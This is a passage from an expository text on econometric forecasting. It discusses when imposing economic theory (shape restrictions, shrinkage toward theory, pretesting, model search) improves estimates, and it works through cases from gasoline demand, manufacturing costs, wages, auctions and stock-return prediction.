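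The restricted curves sloped downwards everywhere. The researchers then used each set of estimates to calculate the deadweight loss of a tax that raised the price from $1.215 to $1.436 a gallon. Deadweight loss is the harm a tax does to buyers beyond the money it raises, shown here as a percentage of the tax paid.

| Method | Income of $42,500 | Income of $57,500 | Income of $72,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
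| Log–log equation | 4.10% | 4.12% | 4.13% |
| Unrestricted smoother | 3.86% | 6.06% | 1.71% |
| Smoother with the Slutsky condition | 3.91% | 9.19% | 4.27% |

The log–log equation assumes the same percentage response to price at every income, so the loss it gives barely varies with income. Both smoothers suggest that middle-income households respond more strongly. A Canadian survey showed a similar pattern, with losses of 5.8% for high incomes, 11.1% for middle incomes and 9.4% for low incomes.

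Nobody knows the true losses, so the table cannot show which method is most accurate. Blundell and colleagues note that, with one exception, their 90% confidence bands contain both the restricted and the unrestricted curves, and conclude that the restriction is consistent with the data, though wide bands would contain many other curves too. The table does show that even an inequality can change an estimate considerably. Imposing the Slutsky condition raised the estimated middle-income loss by half and more than doubled the high-income one.

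A fitted curve can violate a condition that the true curve satisfies, even when its equation has the right form. Parmeter and colleagues simulated 100 observations from y = x³ plus noise, with x between −2 and 2. The true curve never falls, but the cubic they fitted by least squares fell in places, as did a kernel smoother. The true curve is flat at x = 0, so a little noise there is enough to tilt the fitted curve downwards.

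Their remedy extends the reweighting method to ordinary regression equations. It multiplies each outcome by an adjustable weight and keeps the weights as close to equal as the conditions allow. They applied it to Norwegian dairy farms, where a standard flexible equation had given one estimated slope the wrong sign for nearly 11% of observations.

### Where the conditions have to hold

*Imposing and Testing for Shape Restrictions in Flexible Parametric Models* (Wolff, 2016) shows that the range over which a condition applies can change the answer. Its example uses annual US manufacturing data from 1947 to 1971 and a cost function, which gives the lowest cost of producing a certain output at given prices of capital, labour, energy and materials.

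If firms minimize costs, a higher input price never lowers total cost, and doubling all input prices doubles it. The cost function is also concave in prices. As one input gets more expensive, each further increase in its price adds less to cost, because firms can use less of that input. Wolff added two conditions that hold in a competitive market: cost rises with output, and the rate of increase never falls.

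The equation he fitted is flexible enough to let any two inputs be substitutes or complements. Without inequality restrictions, the fitted function violated concavity at every point he checked. The usual remedy is to impose concavity at all possible prices, but for this equation that rules out complements. With this restriction, the elasticity between energy and capital was 0.0145, which would make them weak substitutes, although the restriction had already excluded a negative value.

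Wolff preferred to impose all the conditions only near the data, at 226 points along lines from the average observation to each of the 25 yearly ones. The elasticity became −0.1412, which makes energy and capital complements. A 10% rise in energy prices would have increased the 1947 capital stock by about $14 million under the first estimate, but reduced it by about $132 million under the second.

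Restricting the function only near the data also gave a better fit than restricting it at all prices. On a measure where higher is better, the unrestricted function scored 1.44, the function restricted near the data scored 1.26, and a version that met all the conditions at all prices scored 0.27. Of the two restricted versions, standard tests at the 5% level rejected only the one restricted at all prices. An analyst with only that version could have concluded that the data contradicted the theory of cost minimization, when the problem was that the conditions were imposed at prices far from any that firms had faced.

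However, the function may violate the theory elsewhere. Wolff included a wider range of prices to allow for forecasts of taxes and subsidies, and over that range the function restricted near the data broke the concavity condition at 27% of the points. He found that restricting a larger region made the estimates less variable but worsened the fit. As with the supplier's straight line, low variance did not show that the form was right.

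### Can theory supply a credible form?

The conditions in these studies follow from fairly general assumptions about how people and firms make choices. Economists have argued since 1939 about whether theory can justify anything more specific. That year, the League of Nations published a study in which the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen explained fluctuations in investment as a weighted sum of profits, interest rates and other factors.

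Keynes (1939), in *Official Papers*, reviewed the study and argued that the method could neither discover nor refute causes, only attach numbers to a complete list of causes that economists had already worked out. He particularly objected to the linear form, in which doubling a rise in profits always doubles its effect on investment. He called it "ridiculous" to suppose that all economic forces worked like this.

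As an alternative, Tinbergen had suggested approximating a curve with two straight lines, one for ordinary conditions and one for extreme ones. Keynes objected to this too, because he thought that changing the coefficients in this way would make it easy to fit any explanation to any facts. He asked whether the results were unique only if the investigator already knew the type of function.

Tinbergen (1940), in *On a Method of Statistical Business-Cycle Research. A Reply*, agreed that his measurements depended on a given mathematical form, but defended the straight line. He argued that almost any curve is close to a line over a short enough interval, and that some economic relationships have been observed to be linear. He also thought it natural to begin with the simplest assumption compatible with theory, and said that scatter diagrams would reveal a serious departure from it. He denied that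 using curves gave an investigator unlimited freedom, because the coefficients could not vary erratically from one value to the next, and he invited doubters to try it.

His most interesting argument was that adding up many individual responses can produce a total that is much closer to a straight line than any of them. The gas supplier's case illustrates this well. Suppose each household turns on its heating when the temperature falls below its own threshold, and then burns h units more for every further degree of cold. Each household's demand has a sharp bend. But if the thresholds are spread evenly between 12 and 18 degrees, average heating demand is

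- h(15 − t) when t is below 12 degrees
- h(18 − t)²/12 when t is between 12 and 18 degrees

The total is exactly linear on cold days and curved in milder weather. This gives the supplier a reason to use a line in winter and shows where the line will fail. Tinbergen's argument is strongest when the investigator knows something about the individual responses.

Keynes (1940) replied in *On a Method of Statistical Business-Cycle Research. A Comment* that he thought it was ridiculous to assume all relationships were linear, but not that every linear relationship was ridiculous. He also doubted that seventy statisticians, working separately from the same data, would get the same results. Both men accepted that the method needed a functional form from outside the data, but they disagreed about whether a simple default, checked against a scatter diagram, was good enough.

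In *Measurement Without Theory*, a review of a book by Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, Koopmans (1947) criticized the opposite practice of using as little theory as possible. Burns and Mitchell had measured the ups and downs of many economic series this way. Koopmans argued that nobody can choose which series to measure without some idea of what drives them.

His main argument concerned equations that hold at the same time. The price and quantity of coffee, for example, depend on the behaviour of both growers and drinkers, so a curve fitted to past prices and quantities may describe neither group's behaviour. Without experiments, an investigator can separate the two only by specifying the form of each equation, and above all which variables belong in it. If bad weather affects growers but not drinkers, changes in the weather shift the supply curve along the demand curve, revealing the demand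 curve's slope.

Koopmans objected to relying on the combined pattern even for forecasting, because it lasts only as long as all the behaviour behind it. He called it "an instrument of unknown reliability". He also argued that stronger assumptions let an investigator extract more information from the same data, but acknowledged that the results are only as valid as the assumptions, some of which the data cannot test.

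Leamer (1985) recalls a comment by T. C. Liu that the necessary assumptions were unlikely to be available. Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, raised the same doubt and called the restrictions in large economic models "incredible". He argued that even the coffee example fails. American coffee drinkers who read about a frost in Brazil may stock up before the price rises, so the weather belongs in the demand equation too.

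Almost anything that helps people predict prices can enter an equation in this way. Sims concluded that modellers who left a variable out of one equation but not another were often relying on intuitions about psychology rather than on economic theory.

This criticism applies to claims that a variable has exactly no effect. It does not apply to the Slutsky condition, for example, which excludes no variable from the demand for gasoline. Qin (2023), in *Redirect the Probability Approach in Econometrics Towards PAC Learning, Part II*, draws on machine learning to object more broadly that models deduced in advance generally do not match the data. Qin argues that economists should first learn a suitable model from the data and only then test its parameters, which is easier with thousands of observations than with forty.

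Sims did not think false restrictions made a model useless for forecasting. He noted that restricted estimates can have smaller errors than unrestricted ones even when the restrictions are false, which agrees with the condition on λ. He expected modellers to notice very false restrictions because they would fit the data badly. In the earlier calculations, however, a standard test often misses a restriction that is false enough to make forecasts worse.

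Sims proposed treating all the variables alike instead. Christiano (2012) describes Sims's replacement for models with doubtful exclusions as the vector autoregression, in which each variable depends on the past values of every variable in the system. Sims estimated one with six variables. If such a system uses four past values of each, every equation has 24 coefficients and a constant. With 100 quarters of data, estimating those 25 parameters adds roughly 0.25σ² to the variance of the fitted values, the same amount as the supplier's ninth-degree polynomial.

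## Using a theory without imposing it

Dropping a doubtful theory, as Sims did, removes its bias but also discards whatever information it contained. Imposing the theory uses that information, but if the theory is slightly wrong, more data will not remove the bias.

Fessler and Kasy (2019), in *How to Use Economic Theory to Improve Estimators*, propose a compromise between imposing a theory and ignoring it. It is meant for theories that are only approximately correct, as they think many economic theories are. By "approximately correct" they mean that the restrictions are false by about as much as the standard errors of the unrestricted estimates. Around that size of error, the condition on λ switches from favouring a restriction to opposing it, so neither option is clearly better.

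### Why testing first performs badly

A common compromise is to impose the theory unless a test rejects it, which statisticians call pretesting. The gas supplier could decide in this way whether to drop the squared temperature term. If the noise is normal with known variance, the mean squared error of the coefficient, in units of its squared standard error, is as follows:

| True β₂, in standard errors | Always drop | Always estimate | Drop unless a 5% test rejects β₂ = 0 | Move the estimate one standard error towards zero |
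|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.44 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 1.21 | 2.00 |

Pretesting does well when the true coefficient is zero, and fairly well when the coefficient is so large that the test almost always detects it. In between, it does worse than always estimating the term. If the true coefficient is two standard errors from zero, the test drops the term about half the time, which sets the coefficient to 0. The rest of the time, the estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors to pass the test, so it averages about 2.8 standard errors, well above the true value of 2.

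The last column shows soft thresholding, which moves the estimate towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. A small change in the data makes only a small change in the estimate. But even very large coefficients come out one standard error too small on average, which doubles their mean squared error.

*Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2023) applies both methods to a study of newspapers and turnout in American presidential elections. The original estimate, which can be biased if a newspaper's effect varies across places and periods, suggested that one more newspaper raised turnout by 0.26 percentage points (standard error 0.09). A less restrictive estimate was 0.43 (standard error 0.14). The gap between the two is about 1.6 times its own standard error, so choosing between them with a 5% test would give 0.26. Soft thresholding gives about 0.36, using the threshold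 of 0.64 standard errors that the paper calculates for this case.

They find that pretesting performs especially badly when the bias of the restricted estimate is about 1.96 times the standard error of the gap. Pretesting's mean squared error is then 75% higher than the unrestricted estimate's and 118% higher than that of an ideal method that is given the maximum possible bias. Soft thresholding is never more than 46% worse than the ideal method.

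A stricter test doesn't solve the problem. If a coefficient's true value lies exactly at the test's threshold, the test drops it about half the time, so a higher threshold means a larger possible loss. *Empirical MSE Minimization to Estimate a Scalar Parameter* (2020) notes that as a pretest estimator gets closer to one that always finds the right model in large samples, its worst-case error grows without limit.

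*Restricted nonlinear shrinkage of high-dimensional residual covariance matrices in multivariate regressions* (2026) gives a guarantee for a smoother method, which gives the restriction less weight as the evidence against it grows. However false the restriction is, the method's expected loss exceeds that of the unrestricted method by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. The variance that a true restriction saves is also proportional to 1/n, so the guarantee doesn't show that the possible harm is small compared with the possible benefit.

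Combining a biased estimate with an unbiased one also makes it harder to calculate a margin of error. Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, explain that the distribution of the combined estimate depends on the unknown bias, so a confidence interval that uses the biased estimate requires an assumed limit on that bias. They suggest calculating intervals for a range of limits and reporting the b-value, the limit at which the result stops being statistically significant. They prefer soft thresholding to pretesting for this purpose, partly because its worst-case error is lower. Judging whether the bias could be as large as the b-value then requires outside knowledge.

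### Estimating how far to trust a theory

Fessler and Kasy use the data to estimate how far the theory is from the truth, and adjust the estimates accordingly. Suppose the gas supplier serves ten towns and wants to know how much demand per household rises in each town for every degree of cold. If houses and boilers are much the same everywhere, all ten slopes should be equal. Applied to this theory, the method has four steps:

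1. Estimate each town's slope separately, ignoring the theory. Call the sampling variance of an estimate v.
2. Model each true slope as a value that fits the theory, here a common slope, plus a random deviation with mean zero and variance τ².
3. Estimate the common slope and τ² from the ten separate estimates.
4. Replace each town's estimate with a weighted average, giving weight τ²/(τ² + v) to its own estimate and v/(τ² + v) to the common slope.

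The third step is possible because the separate estimates should scatter around the common slope with variance τ² + v. If v is 1 for every town and the average squared distance from the common slope is 3, the estimate of τ² is 3 − 1 = 2. If the average squared distance is 1 or less, sampling noise alone could explain the scatter, so the estimate of τ² is zero and the method imposes the theory.

The weights in the fourth step minimize the mean squared error. If a town's own estimate gets weight w, the variance is w²v and the average squared bias is (1 − w)²τ². Their sum is lowest when w = τ²/(τ² + v). With τ² = 2 and v = 1, each town's own estimate gets two-thirds of the weight, and the mean squared error is 0.67. Ignoring the theory (w = 1) gives an error of 1, and imposing it (w = 0) gives 2. These figures leave out the error in estimating τ² and the common slope, which would be noticeable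 with only ten towns.

The amount of shrinkage depends on how good each town's data are. With τ² = 2, a town's own estimate gets a third of the weight if the town has few records and v = 4, but 95% if it has long records and v = 0.1. As data accumulate, v approaches zero and the theory loses its influence, so a false theory does not bias the estimates permanently.

When the estimates are correlated, matrices replace the simple weights. Let b be the list of unrestricted estimates, V their covariance matrix, and b₀ the estimated values that fit the theory. The final estimates are

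b₀ + (I + V/τ²)⁻¹(b − b₀)

where I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, because it resembles Bayesian estimation but estimates the prior distribution from the data.

### Wages and the choice of form

Fessler and Kasy apply their method to the demand for labour, where researchers had reached opposite conclusions about migration's effect on wage inequality. Kasy and Fessler (2016) describe the disagreement in *How to use economic theory to improve estimators*, slides for an earlier version of the paper. Borjas and colleagues divided workers into four education groups, used national data over time, and concluded that migration had increased wage inequality. Card used two education groups, treated migrants and natives as separate types of worker, compared cities, and concluded that it had not.

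Both used versions of a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. In its basic form, this implies that

log(relative wage of two groups) = constant + θ × log(relative labour supply)

Fessler and Kasy conclude that the answer depended on the choice of functional form, but their own estimates suggest that it also depended on the data, which differed between the two sides. They fitted the same form of relationship between supply and wages, with two education groups, to both kinds of data, though the two regressions controlled differently for changes over time. National data from 1963 to 2008 gave θ = −0.64, and a panel of American states gave θ = −0.06, with a standard error of 0.04. If the relative supply of educated workers rose by 10%, their relative wage would fall by about 6% under the first estimate but only 0.6% under the second.

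They then divided workers into eight groups by education and experience to allow for more varied relationships. A flexible equation for eight groups has 56 slopes, so its estimates are noisy. They shrank these estimates towards the two-group theory and calculated how changes in labour supply alone would have affected wages from the 1960s onwards.

The two-group theory implied that supply changes had modestly narrowed wage differences, so something else, such as changing demand for skills, must have caused the rise in inequality. The unrestricted estimates suggested that supply had narrowed wage differences for three decades and then widened them for two. The shrunken estimates showed a similar pattern with smaller changes. The estimated τ² was somewhat larger than the sampling variance of the unrestricted coefficients, so the theory fitted poorly and received less than half the weight. Imposing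 the theory would have hidden the later widening, although nobody knows whether it was real.

Fessler and Kasy also applied the method to the gasoline survey that Blundell and colleagues had studied, shrinking the estimates towards the Slutsky condition. The unrestricted estimates violated the condition at high and low prices. The method gave more weight to theory in this application, and the final estimates were closer to the restricted ones.

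The 2016 slides also report simulations in which the true coefficients are known. Selected results are below, with mean squared errors scaled so that the shrinkage method's is 1.

| Simulated labour markets | Imposing the theory | Ignoring the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Theory exactly true, 200 markets | 0.18 | 1.47 |
| Small departures, 50 markets, more noise | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Small departures, 50 markets, less noise | 1.55 | 1.15 |
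| Small departures, 200 markets, less noise | 7.76 | 1.04 |
| Large departures, 200 markets | 15.04 | 1.03 |

Shrinkage beat ignoring the theory in all eight designs that Kasy and Fessler tried, though often by only a few per cent. Its advantage over imposing the theory was much larger when the theory was badly wrong. But when the theory was exactly true, shrinkage had more than five times the error of imposing it. A forecaster with strong evidence for a form therefore gives up a lot of accuracy by treating it as uncertain.

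Shrinkage can also be worse than ignoring the theory. Fessler and Kasy prove that it has a lower average error whatever the true coefficients are, but only when the unrestricted estimates are normally distributed, equally precise and uncorrelated, and the theory imposes enough restrictions. With equality restrictions, their number must be greater than half the number of coefficients plus two.

They give a counterexample in which the estimates are not equally precise. Half the coefficients are zero, as the theory predicts, and are estimated without error. The other half equal 2, and their estimates have a variance of 2. The first half fits the theory so well that the estimated τ² is zero, and the method then sets the other half to zero too. The average squared error is 2, compared with 1 for the unrestricted estimates.

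### Penalizing departures from a theory

Fessler and Kasy's method requires a flexible equation in which the theory appears as restrictions on the coefficients. It is hard to write many theories in this way. Mao and Zheng (2020), in *Structural Regularization*, avoid the difficulty by using the theory to generate artificial data:

1. Fit the theoretical model to half of the real data.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate a large data set, and fit a flexible equation, such as a polynomial, to the simulated data. Call the resulting coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on.
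3. Fit the same flexible equation to the other half of the real data, choosing coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on that minimize the sum of squared gaps plus k × Σ(cⱼ − aⱼ)².

With k = 0, the theory has no effect. As k grows, the fitted curve approaches the theoretical one. Mao and Zheng choose k by cross-validation. They repeatedly leave out part of the data, fit the curve to the rest, and choose the k whose curves best predict the omitted parts.

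If the predictors are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, each coefficient is a weighted average of the least-squares estimate, with weight 1/(1 + k), and the theoretical value, with weight k/(1 + k). Fessler and Kasy use the same kind of average, with v/τ² in place of k.

One of Mao and Zheng's simulations is of sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Suppose each of n bidders privately values the object at between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. In equilibrium, each bids (n − 1)/n of their value. The highest value averages n/(n + 1), so the theory predicts an average winning bid of (n − 1)/(n + 1), with no parameters to estimate.

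Mao and Zheng made the theory wrong by drawing the values from a distribution in which low values were more common. They simulated 100 auctions with 5 to 30 bidders, and then predicted the average winning bid for up to 50 bidders. Over 100 repetitions, the mean squared errors, in the paper's units, were:

| Method | Within the range of the data | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 0.14 | 595 |
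| Theory | 98.5 | 161 |
| Polynomial with a penalty for departing from the theory | 0.24 | 12.9 |

The ordinary polynomial was best within the range of the data, but its predictions beyond that range were very inaccurate. The theory gave the wrong level for the winning bid, but it correctly implied that each extra bidder raises the winning bid by less than the last. The penalty used this information without forcing the curve to the wrong level.

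In another experiment, the bidders departed from the optimal strategy at random. Beyond the range of the data, the penalized polynomial had an error of 818, nearly all of it variance, compared with 19 for the ordinary polynomial and 98 for the theory. Mao and Zheng write that their method had much lower errors beyond that range in all their auction experiments, but their own figures for this one contradict that.

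Macroeconomists had already used artificial data in a similar way. Before estimating a vector autoregression like Sims's, Del Negro and Schorfheide (2004) in effect added data simulated from an economic theory to the real data. The simulated data act as a prior, a description of which parameter values are plausible before anyone looks at the real data. Adding 50 simulated quarters to 100 real ones would give the theory a third of the weight.

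### Keeping the theory and searching around it

The methods so far require a flexible alternative to the theory, but often the main worry is that the theory has left something out. In *Model Discovery and Trygve Haavelmo’s Legacy*, Hendry and Johansen (2012) propose keeping all the theory's variables in the equation and searching only among additional ones. They first remove from each additional variable the part that the theory's variables can predict.

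Let Φ be the table of the theory's variables, with coefficients β, and let W be a table of other candidates, with coefficients γ. The general equation is

y = Φβ + Wγ + ε

Regress each candidate on the theory's variables, and write the result as W = ΦG + U. The matrix G contains the regression coefficients, and U contains the residuals, which are orthogonal to Φ, so ΦᵀU = 0. Substituting for W gives

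y = Φ(β + Gγ) + Uγ + ε

Now fit this equation by least squares, keeping any selection of the columns of U. Because these columns are orthogonal to Φ, they have no effect on the estimated coefficients of Φ, which are always

(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy = β + Gγ + (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀε

If the extra variables are irrelevant, γ is zero and the middle term disappears. The remainder equals the estimate from fitting the theory alone, so its distribution doesn't depend on how many candidates the search examined. If the search used the original columns of W instead, the theory's coefficients would change with every variable added or dropped.

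If some extra variables do matter, the estimates centre on β + Gγ instead of β, the same bias as when the forecaster fits the theory alone. Suppose that each extra degree of warmth lowers gas demand by 2 units, each unit of wind raises it by 1, and each extra degree tends to bring 0.5 units more wind. A model with temperature alone gives a slope of −2 + 0.5 × 1 = −1.5, and so does Hendry and Johansen's method. But their method's search can also find the part of wind that temperature doesn't predict, and estimate its coefficient as about 1. The supplier can then improve its forecasts and recover the true temperature effect, −1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −2.

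The search is more likely to find missing variables when their effects are strong. Hendry and Johansen simulated 100 observations with ten possible predictors and tested each candidate at the 1% level. When the theory was complete, the search added nothing in 91% of trials. They then used a theory that contained only two of four relevant variables, and rejected it if the selected extras were jointly significant. They rejected it in 99.8% of trials when each true coefficient was five standard errors, in 78% when it was three, and in 8.5% when it was one. Since they also rejected the complete theory in 3.5% of trials, the procedure could hardly detect the weakest omissions. Those omissions matter little to a forecaster, because including a variable with a coefficient of one standard error makes forecasts neither better nor worse on average.

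Hendry and Johansen's description of checking many candidates as almost costless holds for the theory's coefficients but not for the forecasts, which also include any irrelevant variables that pass the test by chance. Each of these adds more error than a parameter chosen in advance, because a variable passes only if its estimated coefficient is large. With 100 mutually uncorrelated irrelevant candidates, a 1% test lets through one on average, but the search adds about 8.4σ²/n to the mean squared error of the fitted values, about as much as eight parameters chosen in advance. A 0.1% test reduces this to about 1.3σ²/n but is more likely to miss variables that matter.

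Castle and Hendry, in *An improved approach to empirical modelling*, illustrate the method with 73 quarters of British data from 1958 to 1976. In their theory, the logarithm of consumption depends on the logarithm of income and on consumption in the previous quarter. The residuals had a standard deviation of 1.0%. They tested twelve candidates, including longer lags, inflation and a tax change, and kept four, which was strong evidence that the theory was incomplete. When they searched again using the original variables, the standard deviation fell to 0.64%.

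This improvement is in-sample, so it does not show that the new equation forecasts better. Castle and Hendry also took the inflation and tax variables from a well-known 1978 study of the same data, so they already had a good idea of what to look for. Once they had rejected the theory, they let the second search drop the theory's variables, so the guarantee about their coefficients no longer applied.

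### When the theory has the wrong form

Hendry and Johansen's guarantee holds only if the theory contains every relevant variable and no irrelevant ones, with each variable in its true functional form. Their result therefore protects a correct form while the forecaster searches for other variables, but it does not help the forecaster find that form. If gas demand follows a curve and the theory specifies a straight line, the method keeps the straight line that fits best over the recorded temperatures. The search can correct this only if the candidates include nonlinear terms.

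Castle and Hendry suggest including non-linear functions of the theory's own variables among the candidates. Hendry (2016), in *Deciding between Alternative Approaches in Macroeconomics*, gives a general equation that does this. He converts the variables into principal components, which are weighted sums that are uncorrelated with one another. For each component u, he then adds u², u³ and u × e^(−|u|). The last term grows in magnitude as u moves away from zero, peaks when u is 1 or −1, and then fades towards zero, so it can represent an effect that is strongest for moderate values.

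The number of terms rises quickly. With five variables and four lags, Hendry's equation has 104 terms. It also has a separate indicator for each period, to pick up outliers and sudden shifts. With 100 quarters of data, these indicators bring the total to 204 terms. Because there are more terms than observations, the algorithm has to search them in blocks.

If the supplier's theory is a straight line but demand follows a logistic curve, a squared or cubed term will probably pass the test with enough data. That would show that the line is wrong, but the search could not select the logistic curve, because it is not among the candidates. If the squared term came from a component that mixed temperature and wind, the supplier would not know which of the two effects was curved.

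## Whether theory-constrained models forecast better than flexible ones

Simulations can show when a restriction ought to help, because the researcher knows the true curve. Testing whether restrictions help in practice requires comparing forecasts with real outcomes that were not used to fit the model. Many such comparisons use stock returns, because the monthly records are long, the noise is severe, and economic theory gives some conditions that a forecast should satisfy but no equation for it.

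### Restrictions on stock-return forecasts

Researchers usually try to forecast the equity premium, which is the return on the stock market minus the return on safe short-term government debt. The simplest forecast is the average of past premiums. Goyal and Welch showed in 2008 that regressions on well-known predictors, such as the ratio of dividends to prices, mostly forecast worse than this average. The usual yardstick is

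out-of-sample R² = 1 − (model's mean squared forecast error) / (historical average's mean squared forecast error)

so a negative value means that the average did better.

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, added two weak restrictions to regressions that forecast stock returns. If an estimated slope had a sign that contradicted theory, they set it to zero. If the forecast premium was negative, they also set it to zero, reasoning that investors would not hold risky shares if they expected to earn less than on safe debt. With these restrictions, many of the regressions forecast returns better than the historical average did.

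The gains in accuracy were small. One of the better predictors, the ratio of smoothed past earnings to price, had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.43%. Campbell and Thompson argued that even this is useful, because an investor who trades on a forecast raises average returns by a proportion of roughly R² divided by the market's squared Sharpe ratio. (The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe rate, divided by its standard deviation.) The squared monthly Sharpe ratio was about 1.2%, so the investor's average return would rise by about 36% (0.43/1.2).

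However, an R² of 0.43% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.07 between forecasts and returns. Even with 80 years of monthly data, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.03, so a gain large enough to interest an investor can be hard to distinguish from luck.

Replacing negative forecasts with zero also wastes information, because it leaves the estimated equation unchanged. *Forecasting Stock Returns under Economic Constraints* (Pettenuzzo, Timmermann and Valkanov, 2014) instead imposes constraints while estimating the parameters. One version requires the forecast premium to be zero or higher at every value of the predictor seen so far. Another requires the market's expected annual Sharpe ratio to stay between 0 and 1.

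Suppose, for example, that the premium averages 0.5% a month, and a predictor has ranged from 1 to 5 with an average of 3. The forecast is 0.5 + b(x − 3), which stays at or above zero across that range only if b is between −0.25 and 0.25. If noise produces an estimate of b = 0.6, Campbell and Thompson's rule replaces the negative forecast at x = 1 but keeps the forecast of 1.7% at x = 5. Constraining the estimate of b also lowers the forecast at x = 5, to 1.0% at most. Pettenuzzo and colleagues found that their constraints reduced uncertainty about the parameters and improved out-of-sample forecasts, by both statistical and economic measures.

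These restrictions limit the damage from a badly estimated slope, but they cannot keep a predictor useful. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, re-examined 29 variables from 26 papers published after the 2008 study, along with the original 17, using data through 2021. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample. A handful still performed reasonably well. Most of these variables had been proposed with an economic rationale, so a plausible rationale and a slope with the expected sign did not guarantee that a variable would keep forecasting well.

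### Fitting in one setting and forecasting in another

In most forecasting tests, the training and test data come from the same setting. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, studied forecasts across different settings. They used 44 sets of experimental data in which people stated their certainty equivalent for each lottery, meaning the sure amount they considered as good as the lottery. The sets differed in their participants and lotteries.

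The economic models were expected utility and prospect theory, which predict a certainty equivalent from a few parameters describing how people value money and weigh probabilities. The flexible models were machine-learning methods such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The flexible models predicted better when the training and test data came from the same set, but the economic models did better when the researchers fitted the models to one set and tested them on another.

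This reversal can arise if, for example, people value an amount x at x^0.8. A 50% chance of $100 is then worth 100 × 0.5^(1/0.8), or about $42. A researcher can estimate the exponent from lotteries with prizes up to $100 and use it to predict that a 50% chance of $1,000 is worth about $420. A random forest trained on the same lotteries cannot predict more than $100, because it averages the answers in its training data. Within the original range, though, the forest could fit the answers more closely than the formula by capturing quirks that the formula misses.

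In a new setting, the restriction both reduces variance and determines how the prediction changes when the inputs change. The flexible method had to learn that relationship from earlier cases, which may no longer be relevant. The restriction helps only if it describes something the settings share. If people in the new setting value money differently, the old exponent will be wrong, and the error will affect the formula's predictions for every lottery.

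Andrews and colleagues also derive forecast intervals for the error in a new setting. The guarantee behind these intervals assumes that the settings are independent draws from a common population. A forecaster moving from experiments with students to decisions by pension funds would have to ask whether that assumption is reasonable.

### Simple and complex methods

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) covers a wider range of problems, drawing on 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. None of the papers found evidence that, on balance, favoured complexity. In the 25 papers that allowed a numerical comparison, complexity raised forecast error by 27% on average.

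The review calls a procedure simple if the people who use its forecasts can easily understand the method, how it represents existing knowledge, the relationships within each model, and the relationships among models, forecasts and decisions. The number of parameters is not part of the definition. A no-change forecast is therefore simple although it contains almost no theory, while an equation derived from a detailed economic theory may be complex. The review thus supports methods that people can understand, which overlap only partly with methods constrained by theory.

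It also predates some important successes for flexible methods. *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) describes a contest to forecast 42,840 related series of Walmart sales. The best entries relied on machine learning, and the winner's error was more than 20% below that of the best standard benchmark. Thousands of products with similar weekly patterns gave these methods far more evidence than a single series could.

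Having many records does not always make a flexible model forecast well. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used a large survey of American families to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) cites the finding that the winning entries were only modestly better than a model with four variables chosen by an expert. The paper's own test covered hundreds of outcomes, too many for experts to build a model for each, so it compared the machine-learning models with a deliberately simple benchmark. Most outcomes were hard to predict.

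### Why error can fall again

The case for flexible models rests partly on a pattern called double descent, which the rule σ²p/n does not cover. As the number of parameters p approaches the number of observations n, the error on new data rises sharply. Beyond that point, many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and the error can fall again.

The second fall depends on which perfect fit the forecaster chooses, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Kelly's slides on flexible models in finance, *The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), explain that adding parameters gives more perfect fits to choose from, so the smallest sum gets smaller. The chosen fit's forecasts then vary less from sample to sample.

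Independent, normally distributed predictors with a variance of 1 allow an exact calculation. Let S be the variance of the predictable part of the outcome, spread evenly on average over all p predictors. With fewer predictors than observations, least squares has no bias and a variance of σ²p/(n − p − 1), as before. With more predictors than observations, the smallest perfect fit has

squared bias = S(1 − n/p)

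variance = σ²n/(p − n − 1)

The bias arises because n observations reveal the coefficients in only n of p possible directions, and the method sets the rest to zero. Here are the results for 12 observations, σ² = 1 and S = 0.2:

| Number of predictors | Squared bias | Variance | Error in addition to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (forecast the known mean) | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
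| 10 | 0 | 10.000 | 10.000 |
| 14 | 0.029 | 12.000 | 12.029 |
| 24 | 0.100 | 1.091 | 1.191 |
| 120 | 0.180 | 0.112 | 0.292 |
| 12,000 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.201 |

The model with 12,000 predictors forecasts far better than the one with six, even though both include every relevant predictor. But it is almost identical to forecasting the mean, and slightly less accurate. The two formulas imply that the smallest perfect fit beats the mean only if S/σ² is greater than p/(p − n − 1). This threshold is always above 1, so the predictable part of the outcome would have to vary more than the noise.

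Image recognition can meet that condition, but return forecasting falls far short of it. In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) notes that R² in return forecasting rarely exceeds 5%, which makes S/σ² about 0.05. He also cites a result by Shen and Xiu that, when signals are weak, large models beat a forecast of zero only with a substantial penalty on the coefficients. Double descent is real, but a falling error curve does not show that a model has found a predictable pattern.

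### Twelve months of returns and 12,000 features

Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. They reason that when the true equation is unknown, a small model approximates it badly, and adding parameters improves the approximation. They prove that, under their assumptions, this improvement can outweigh the harm to forecasts from estimating more parameters than there are observations.

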